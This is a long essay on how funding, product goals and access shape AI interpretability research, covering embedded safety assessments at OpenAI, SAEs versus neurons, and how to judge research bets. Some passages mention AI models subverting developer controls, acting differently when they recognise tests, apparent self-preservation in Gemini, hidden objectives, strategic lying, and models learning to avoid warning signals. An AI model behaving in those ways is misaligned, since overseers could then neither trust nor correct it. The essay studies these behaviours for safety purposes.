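Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its researchers will use its own platform and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. The arrangement could improve OpenAI's models without the public learning much about how safe they are. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the arrangement's success, since a good result would be strong advertising for Silico.

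Mowshowitz also complains that none of this meets Altman's September promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors are open about the restrictions. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to publicly explain the limits of its work was an essential part of the agreement. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, OpenAI can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

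### Transluce's different incentives

Transluce has no shareholders who expect a return. It develops activation readers and other tools for studying models, including Docent, a product for analysing what AI agents have done. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for the assessment, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and office space.

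Its staff are to start in early December with access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning, records of earlier training and tests, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can also use some of their own tools. The announcement doesn't mention access to activations, which the organisation is known for reading, so its staff may spend most of the assessment reading text.

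Transluce controls the content of its report, apart from OpenAI's redactions. The report can't include results on internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the most capable models are often still internal. Transluce will send the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

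A nonprofit that exists to inform the public has good reason to publish results that embarrass a developer, while a company that sells to developers could lose business by doing so. But Transluce also faces pressure not to embarrass OpenAI, which approves the people Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. The two organisations also plan a deeper assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, and have not yet settled the details.

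## How funding and product goals influence the choice

Goodfire has investors to satisfy, Transluce has none, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fund interpretability from much larger budgets. If funding determined which methods they use, their choices would differ in predictable ways, and some do. But there are only a few cases, and most of the evidence comes from the organisations' own accounts, where a company has little reason to disclose that it chose a method to please investors.

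### Why companies might underfund basic research

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that private companies invest too little in basic research because much of the benefit goes to others. Knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on. It is also hard to sell, since buyers can't judge a finding's value before seeing it and have less reason to pay afterwards. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) adds that buyers can gain even if a sale falls through, because knowing roughly what a reputable seller has found is useful. The problem is worst for basic research, whose main use is in further research that nobody can predict.

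Suppose a general method for understanding networks costs $20 million to develop and would be worth a total of $100 million to everyone who could use it. A startup that can charge for only a tenth of that value takes in $10 million, so it loses $10 million on a project that leaves the world $80 million better off.

Nelson later returned to the argument in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*. He thought most of it had held up, but that he had been partly wrong on one point, because companies can sometimes patent basic results.

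If the argument holds for interpretability, companies will work on what they can charge for, such as a detector for one customer's data, and leave general questions to universities and nonprofits. Goodfire's sales fit this prediction. It charges for its platform and its engineers' time, so customers don't have to put a price on a finding in advance. Its publications fit less well. Goodfire said in its February funding announcement that it fundamentally believes in basic research, and it has studied whether neurons are readable, a question as general as any in the field.

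Altman's interest in Cammarata's work, reported by The Information, suggests that such research may still make money indirectly. Cammarata's essay is now free to read, so an acquisition would mainly have brought in the people who could take the work further.

A developer that uses its own findings may be an exception to the argument, because it doesn't need to sell them. If the $20 million method made the developer's own models worth $30 million more, it would be worth funding even if competitors copied it. Arrow also thought that a large company with many small projects could insure itself against failed research, which describes Anthropic fairly well, since it works on nearly every approach at once. But if the developer gained only $15 million from the method, it would drop the project, however much everyone else would benefit. Developers therefore still have weak incentives to pay for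 work that mainly helps outsiders, such as evidence that lets the public check a company's safety claims.

### When results are due

A team that has to show results soon will prefer methods that already work on current models, such as probes, steering and activation readers, to complete reverse engineering.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

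Lindsey's reasons, which have nothing to do with investors, are that models have misbehaved in ways that someone has to investigate now and that their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The urgency comes from the models' progress, as it partly did when Google DeepMind's team changed course a year earlier. Slow progress towards complete explanations could also have led to the same decision, and the two causes are hard to separate.

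OpenAI funded research on weight-sparse models, which is a long way from any commercial use, even though it faces as much competitive pressure as any other company.

### Who uses the results

A customer with a faulty model wants it fixed and may not care why the fix works. This favours detectors, tools for adjusting training, and agents that can work on any customer's model. Researchers who want to persuade other researchers need explanations that others can test, which favours circuits and other detailed accounts of how a model works.

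Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI fits, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main users and the work is to help them debug training runs.

Product goals explain Goodfire's sale to Rakuten less well, because a small fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, found personal data about as well as the SAE probes. A buyer who cared only about the result might have chosen either, but Rakuten had hired a company that specialises in interpretability, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire's expertise probably influenced the choice as much as Rakuten's need did, though Goodfire's argument that probes are easier to extend is also a legitimate reason to choose them.

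### Demand from audits

Rules and public commitments can create customers who would not otherwise exist. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | By |
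|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Put basic internal rules for those safeguards into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

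None of the listed commitments requires an auditor to look inside a model, and outside testing has so far mostly examined behaviour. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside groups had tested GPT-5 in areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work, and cyberattacks. An auditor hired at short notice will probably start with tests like these, because they already exist and don't require access to activations.

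Apollo Research may be an example of where this demand leads. In its first-year report, Apollo Research (2024) described an interpretability team that had published three papers, including one on training sparse dictionaries, and had begun developing tests for deception that use a model's internals. Its 2026 assessment at OpenAI covers whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests or internal use reveal such attempts, and whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable. Apollo can do most of this work using records and behaviour, though the last question could still lead it to examine activations. It may also have chosen this work for reasons other than demand.

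Demand for interpretability would grow if auditors had to show that a model's good behaviour isn't merely a result of recognising a test. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 often linked test awareness to the model's choices, and an auditor who sees only the model's answers can't correct for this. Whether audits increase the use of interpretability will therefore depend more on the standard of evidence auditors must meet than on how many auditors there are.

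### Access to model weights

Reading activations requires either the model's weights or the developer's permission. Outsiders who have neither must use open models or rely on prompting and transcripts.

Transluce's assessment fits this pattern, because the access it has described is mostly to text, which Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can tell an assessor what to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

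Access to a model's activations makes more methods possible, but researchers may still choose the simplest one. For example, the Google DeepMind team that studied Gemini's apparent self-preservation had access to the model's activations but didn't need them.

### Keeping results private

A company that can keep a finding secret keeps more of the benefit, so it is likely to favour methods tied to its own models, data and customers. Researchers who have to publish are likely to prefer methods that others can repeat, usually on open models.

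Google published the designs of its probes for Gemini, which helps its reputation and is useful to others, but it said little about how well the probes perform in its products. The embedded assessments at OpenAI also leave much of the useful information with the company. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

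Anthropic released the training code for its method of describing activations in words, along with trained versions for several open models, even though the method was obviously valuable to the company. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The release gave away less than it might seem, because a version trained for an open model doesn't let anyone read Claude's activations.

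Publishing a method can also bring back improvements that a company would otherwise have to find itself. After Anthropic introduced the J-lens, someone posted a version called the R-lens on the forum LessWrong. It was more faithful in a model's early layers. By October a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme had built that improvement into a third version, the J++ lens, which Anthropic says shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either of the earlier two. The project also released its code.

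### The cost of labour and compute

Analyzing circuits takes a lot of people's time, dictionaries and activation readers take computing power to train, and agents take computing power to run and people's time to check. A group with a small budget should prefer using probes or studying individual neurons, which take little or no training.

Shone and Dunlap, who studied neurons as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, point out that SAEs, probes and steering vectors all need either a trained dictionary or labelled examples, while neurons need neither. This is a practical advantage for two people working on open models.

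Goodfire doesn't fit this pattern. Its work on Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that it could afford to train dictionaries even for very large models, but by November it was arguing for neurons. Using neurons wasn't necessarily cheap either. Goodfire avoided the cost of training a dictionary but paid to run AI agents that experimented on the neurons before describing them.

### Why three kinds of organisation turned to neurons

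The turn to neurons in 2026 is the hardest development to explain by funding. A nonprofit, a venture-backed company and fellows at an AI developer all chose to study neurons within a year. If funding determined which units researchers study, these groups should have chosen different ones.

| Group | Funding | Published | Main argument for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Nonprofit | January 2026 | Circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE entries |
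| Goodfire | Venture capital | October and November 2026 | Researchers misread the classic evidence against neurons |
| Anthropic fellows | AI developer | November 2026 | Standard objections to neurons are weaker than they seemed |

Experimental results explain part of the choice. SAEs had done badly in several comparisons in 2025, including AxBench. Arora and Wu had led AxBench before they led the Transluce paper, so they had good reason to look for something better. Shone and Dunlap also started from published results, testing each of three objections to neurons. But disappointment with SAEs explains why researchers left them better than it explains what they chose next, because the results don't favor only neurons. Kantamneni, who led the study in which SAE probes brought no advantage, went on to help lead Anthropic's work on verbal descriptions.

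People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata helped develop techniques for studying single neurons at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. Tom McGrath came to Goodfire from Google DeepMind. Cammarata's move helps explain why Goodfire returned to neurons, but it can't explain Transluce's paper, which came out nine months before the essay.

Shared open tools explain more of the timing of the turn to neurons. Transluce and the Anthropic fellows both used Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. The fellows also had Anthropic's J-lens and automated descriptions of the model's neurons that other researchers had published in 2024. Language models had become much better at describing neurons since 2023, when GPT-4 did it poorly. This made neurons cheaper to study for every group, whatever its funding. Cost may therefore have mattered a great deal to the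 turn to neurons without explaining any difference between the organisations.

Fashion probably influenced the choice of approach after October. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Shone and Dunlap published two posts about a month later. They had probably started work before the essay appeared, since the posts contain so many experiments, but its reception may have affected how they presented the work or how many people read it.

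Better labels and disappointment with SAEs together are the most convincing explanation for the choice to study neurons. Funding seems to have had more influence on what each group did with them. Goodfire used agents to describe neurons in bulk and published a browsable atlas, which suits a company that sells an agent platform. The fellows tested neurons on safety problems, such as finding hidden behaviours and checking whether a model has really forgotten dangerous knowledge. Uses of probes differ in a similar way, with Google and Anthropic using them to block misuse and Goodfire using them to train models. Product goals may be a better guide to how an organisation will use a method than to which method it will choose.

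### How commercial interest can colour published claims

A company that sells interpretability has an interest in people believing that it works. This affects which results the company emphasises and how broadly it describes them, though it doesn't make the results false. Its supporters may make stronger claims than its researchers would. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the venture firm's page for an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, refers to "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". In October 2026 Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the field's best-known example. Researchers should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a reader who had taken "breakthrough" at face value would have been overconfident in sparse autoencoders.

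The headline claim in Cammarata's essay goes beyond the evidence. Cammarata labels the essay a working hypothesis, but says at the top that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The sparsity measurements that Tigges and colleagues published in support come from a single model with 35 billion parameters.

Readers can check some of this themselves by comparing an announcement with the paper behind it. The paper on Goodfire's hallucination project, for example, gives training much less of the credit than the announcement does. Readers can also check whether the researchers tested what a buyer would otherwise use, as Goodfire did by including DeBERTa. Another check is whether researchers report unfavourable results prominently, as Shone and Dunlap did by putting the weaker results of their neuron detectors in their opening summary.

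The best way to check a result is for someone without a stake in it to repeat the work. Tigges and colleagues described their test in enough detail for inneratom-ai to publish a version 18 days later that covered many more models. Nobody outside OpenAI will be able to check Goodfire's findings on OpenAI's unreleased models this way unless OpenAI provides access.

A nonprofit needs donors and access to models, and an AI developer wants its models to look safe. Transluce has promised to report what access OpenAI refuses, so readers should at least learn which questions Transluce couldn't investigate, even if they can't repeat the work.

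## How to judge in advance which approach will pay off

Companies and funders have to choose between approaches before most of the results exist, so they can't wait for replication to show which results hold. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and Leo Gao of OpenAI gave conflicting advice on how to choose. Nanda's team recommended measurable tasks and simple methods, while Gao defended the older aim of understanding networks completely.

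### The argument for proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that researchers easily fool themselves and recommends tying each project to a proxy task that today's models can perform. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the team it was closer to the real goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently in tests. After about two weeks of free exploration, researchers should normally drop an idea if they can't find a task on which it makes a difference.

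In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues for testing findings on an objective task because this exposes false findings and, if the task is well chosen, true but useless ones.

The task can be as simple as testing a prediction that might fail. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider an answer but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

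Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions might get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Even the auditing game with a hidden objective, which Nanda praises in an interview with 80,000 Hours, has this weakness. One team with a sparse autoencoder won when its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. But the investigators also had the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind points out that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

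### The objection from curiosity

A commenter on the post argued that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, could not have explained how their theories would change the world before they had them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

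*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, pointed it at the sky for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, wants researchers to ask equally basic questions about what thinking is.

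The story is weaker support for undirected research than it first seems. A reader pointed out that Galileo was already deeply involved in the debate about the Earth's place in the universe, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The telescope began as a commercial product, made by a Dutch spectacle-maker. We also remember Galileo because he found something, so we can't judge from his story how often curiosity-driven research finds nothing.

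Nanda's team concedes that some of the field should do open-ended science. But it believes most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so one more pragmatic researcher would contribute more than one more curiosity-driven researcher. The argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, which the team admits is hard to tell.

A better argument against strict time limits comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They then had a concrete task, which was to test whether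 steering with this direction made the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team thinks this style suits Lindsey's group because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where almost any exploration may find something. Researchers without that access have more reason to set a deadline.

### The argument for full understanding

Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse models, gives a personal view, not OpenAI's, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares most current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which provides little information per experiment and can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, often revealing that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Understanding a model's mechanisms could do the same when two explanations predict the same behaviour,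 such as when a model might be scheming or might be harmless.

Gao's other main reason is that advanced AI will probably look very different from today's models, so safety methods that work now may stop working. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail than someone who found it by trial and error, who may get no warning.

Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but thinks full understanding can be measured well enough. One test replaces a model's real activations with ones simulated from the explanations, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. Results on stricter tests tend to look less impressive, which creates a bad incentive, and Gao wants the field to reward rigour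 more.

Gao compares two circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In weight-sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI built the new models to be interpretable, while the old circuit came from an existing model.

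Gao also admitted that neurons picked at random from the sparse models were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a different design that has since done better on this point, in which only a few neurons can be active at once. A language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons and used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That score was 43% higher than for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 61%.

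One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is possible, because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter added that even a complete answer to one question requires proof that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, and asked why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue.

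Another commenter defended it, arguing that simpler methods can ultimately achieve less because a model trained against a warning signal may learn to avoid triggering it. With a deeper understanding, developers could correct whatever caused the warning. This commenter would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

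Much of the dispute disappears if a correct prediction counts as a proxy task. OpenAI's researchers correctly predicted from a circuit that their model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. Partial understanding can also be useful. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data that made Claude answer in Russian, although *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a team must choose between understanding and performance, and that these autoencoders provide neither. The main disagreement is about time. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years, and especially values those that arrive in two to five. Gao hopes to understand a model like GPT-1 first, then use the lessons to build a more capable interpretable model.

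### New predictions or repairs

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by the direction in which it is moving. Every programme has a central idea that its members protect by adjusting other assumptions when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments also predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures that are already known. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, for example, astronomers saved Newton's theory by assuming that there was an unseen planet. This adjustment was progressive because they used it to calculate where to look and found Neptune.

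Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do badly on this test. Their central idea is that networks store overlapping features which a sparse dictionary can recover. Nanda's team predicted that probes built on such a dictionary would generalize better to new kinds of prompts, but they generalized worse. The team would also have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested by steering. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. Most new SAE designs fixed known faults, such as weakened activations and absorption.

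The labels on individual SAE entries also fit known data better than they predict new data. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 79% of randomly chosen entries could be given a rule for when they are active, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data.

The idea of superposition has done better than the tool. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested splitting a network's neurons into several sparser ones. If features interfere because they share neurons, splitting should help most where interference is greatest, and it did. Even random splits gave much of the benefit. The clearest results came from small logical tasks, so they don't show how much superposition a large language model has.

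SAEs have also led to discoveries that nobody predicted. Researchers studying hallucinations came across entries that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these entries made the model invent answers or refuse questions it could have answered. Lakatos's test applies to theories, but an SAE is also an instrument, and a telescope can reveal new moons even if its maker has the wrong theory of optics. A company looking for unknown problems could therefore reasonably keep using SAEs.

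The neuron hypothesis, which holds that most neurons are already interpretable, is harder to judge because its revival is recent. In its favour, Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image networks covered broader concepts instead of unrelated ones. Its weak point is "recursive generalization", the idea that a neuron gains related functions one after another, because researchers can connect almost any two meanings afterwards through a chain of associations. In a fair test, they would write down the links they expect first, then look for them in copies of the model saved earlier in training.

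*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about sparse data and non-negative activations, the best code gives each neuron one meaning if there are enough neurons. If there are too few, the best code spreads meanings over many neurons, in a form that SAEs can recover. This seems to conflict with the results from Cammarata's small networks, so researchers could also learn a lot by varying the number of neurons and concepts in the same experiment.

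### A bet with and without a pilot

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see interpretability as having a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance of its being a medium one. Some invented numbers show when each kind of bet is better. Suppose a safe method costs 1 and returns 3 with probability 0.8, while an ambitious one costs 10 and returns 100 with probability 0.08:

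safe = 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4

ambitious = 0.08 × 100 − 10 = −2

The safe method is clearly better. But suppose a pilot costing 1 can test the ambitious method first. The pilot passes 75% of methods that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail.

If 8 of 100 ambitious programmes would succeed, 6 of them would pass the pilot, along with 18.4 of the 92 that would fail. The funder pays 100 for the pilots and 244 for the 24.4 programmes that pass. The 6 successes return 600, so the gain is 256, or about 2.6 per programme. The ambitious method is now the better choice, although about three quarters of the programmes that pass will still fail.

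| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Safe method | 1.4 |
| Ambitious method, no pilot | −2.0 |
| Pilot passes 75% of successes and 20% of failures | 2.6 |
| Pilot passes 75% of successes and 35% of failures | 1.2 |
| Pilot passes 40% of successes and 20% of failures | 0.0 |

The fourth row describes a pilot that is too easy to pass, for example because it has no serious baseline. The ambitious method then falls below the safe one. The last row describes a pilot that rejects too many good ideas, as a two-week limit might if the work needs two months. Nanda's team worries more about the first mistake, while defenders of curiosity-driven research worry more about the second.

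The result also depends on the 8%, which in practice would be a guess. If the real chance of success were 4%, the ambitious method would lose about 0.2 even with the better pilot. Anyone who uses this kind of calculation should try several probabilities before trusting the answer.

### Signs to watch

For interpretability, the pilot is whatever evidence a funder checks before spending more. Five signs are especially useful.

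| Sign | What to check | A case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gains over tuned baselines | Did the simple method get as much effort? | Much of the advantage of SAE probes vanished when researchers improved the baselines |
| Replication by outsiders | Does it work for people with no stake in it? | inneratom-ai extended Goodfire's test of neurons to 23 models |
| Results that hold on larger models | How fast does the amount left to explain grow? | The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but about 20 times as many |
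| Falling cost per finding | Does the cost include false leads and checking? | Agents run experiments much faster than people can review them |
| Decisions changed | Would the developer have decided differently without it? | Google put probes into Gemini |

The cost per finding is easy to get wrong because it includes the time people spend checking false claims. Suppose an agent produces 100 claims, 10 of them true, and a person needs two hours to check each one. Each true finding then takes 20 hours of human work. Halving the price of running the agent would not change that, but raising the share of true claims to 50% would cut it to four hours.

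A poor choice of scale can also hide a failure. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, noted that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report this damage as a modest rise in loss. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power when it is already low. Gao broadly agreed. Nanda replied that converting loss to computing power is difficult and that researchers did not know how to evaluate SAEs.

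A changed decision is the closest of these signs to a real payoff, but it usually comes last, and relying on it favours methods that are easy to put into a product. Rejecting a two-year-old basic science programme because no developer has acted on it would be unfair, but the programme should still have produced correct predictions, successful replications, or better scores on a test that gets stricter over time.

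### When to spread bets

The invented bet compares one safe project with one ambitious project. The safe one still gains more per unit of money, 1.4 compared with about 0.7 for the ambitious one with the better pilot. A funder with an unlimited supply of equally good safe projects should therefore fund only those. In practice the supply runs out, because a fifth probe for the same kind of misuse adds little to the first four. It then makes sense to put money into something more ambitious.

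Pursuing several approaches works best when they would fail for different reasons. Five independent programmes, each with an 8% chance of success, have about a 34% chance of at least one success. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance stays much closer to 8%. Five sparse autoencoder designs are therefore much less diverse than three projects, one each on sparse autoencoders, weights and activation readers.

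Different approaches may also suit different parts of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that features need to be compressed much more in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons, and that compression everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that when Goodfire's researchers split up the weights of a small model, fewer MLP pieces stayed in use than the model had neurons. If this is right, a company could study MLP layers through their neurons and still need a dictionary for the residual stream.

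A small team may have to concentrate, since two people working on five methods could easily finish none. The field can still try many methods even if no single team does. A commenter on Gao's post welcomed the split between OpenAI and Google DeepMind for this reason, as long as both keep publishing. A company should also concentrate when it has a specific job and a method that already does it well. For example, a company that has to screen millions of requests next month should use a probe.

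### Why neurons were written off too early

In 2026 Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Neurons had looked unpromising in 2022. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models seemed to rarely match one clean feature, and the very low scores that neurons got in 2023 seemed to confirm this.

The observations that had turned researchers away from neurons were largely accurate, but they didn't show that neurons were unreadable. Shone and Dunlap found this when they looked at what neurons write. Language models had also become much better at describing neurons, so the 2023 scores depended on that year's models and tools as well as on the neurons. A funder who treated those scores as a permanent fact about neurons would have missed the revival.

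Lakatos discussed a similar case from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the weights of all atoms are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight of about 35.5 was accurate and seemed to refute this for a century, until scientists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, each with a nearly whole-number weight. Lakatos thought it could be reasonable to stay with a struggling programme, provided its supporters kept an honest public record of its failures.

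Declaring neurons the winner now would be just as premature, while the 90% figure still rests on preliminary audits. The labelling study that inneratom-ai plans will be a fair test of that figure, because Cammarata published it before the study.

Funders can limit the harm from a wrong decision by writing down what would make them reconsider. In 2023, for example, a company could have stopped studying individual neurons but planned to repeat the test once a language model described them better than people did. Rerunning the test on each new generation of models costs far less than keeping a whole team on the method.
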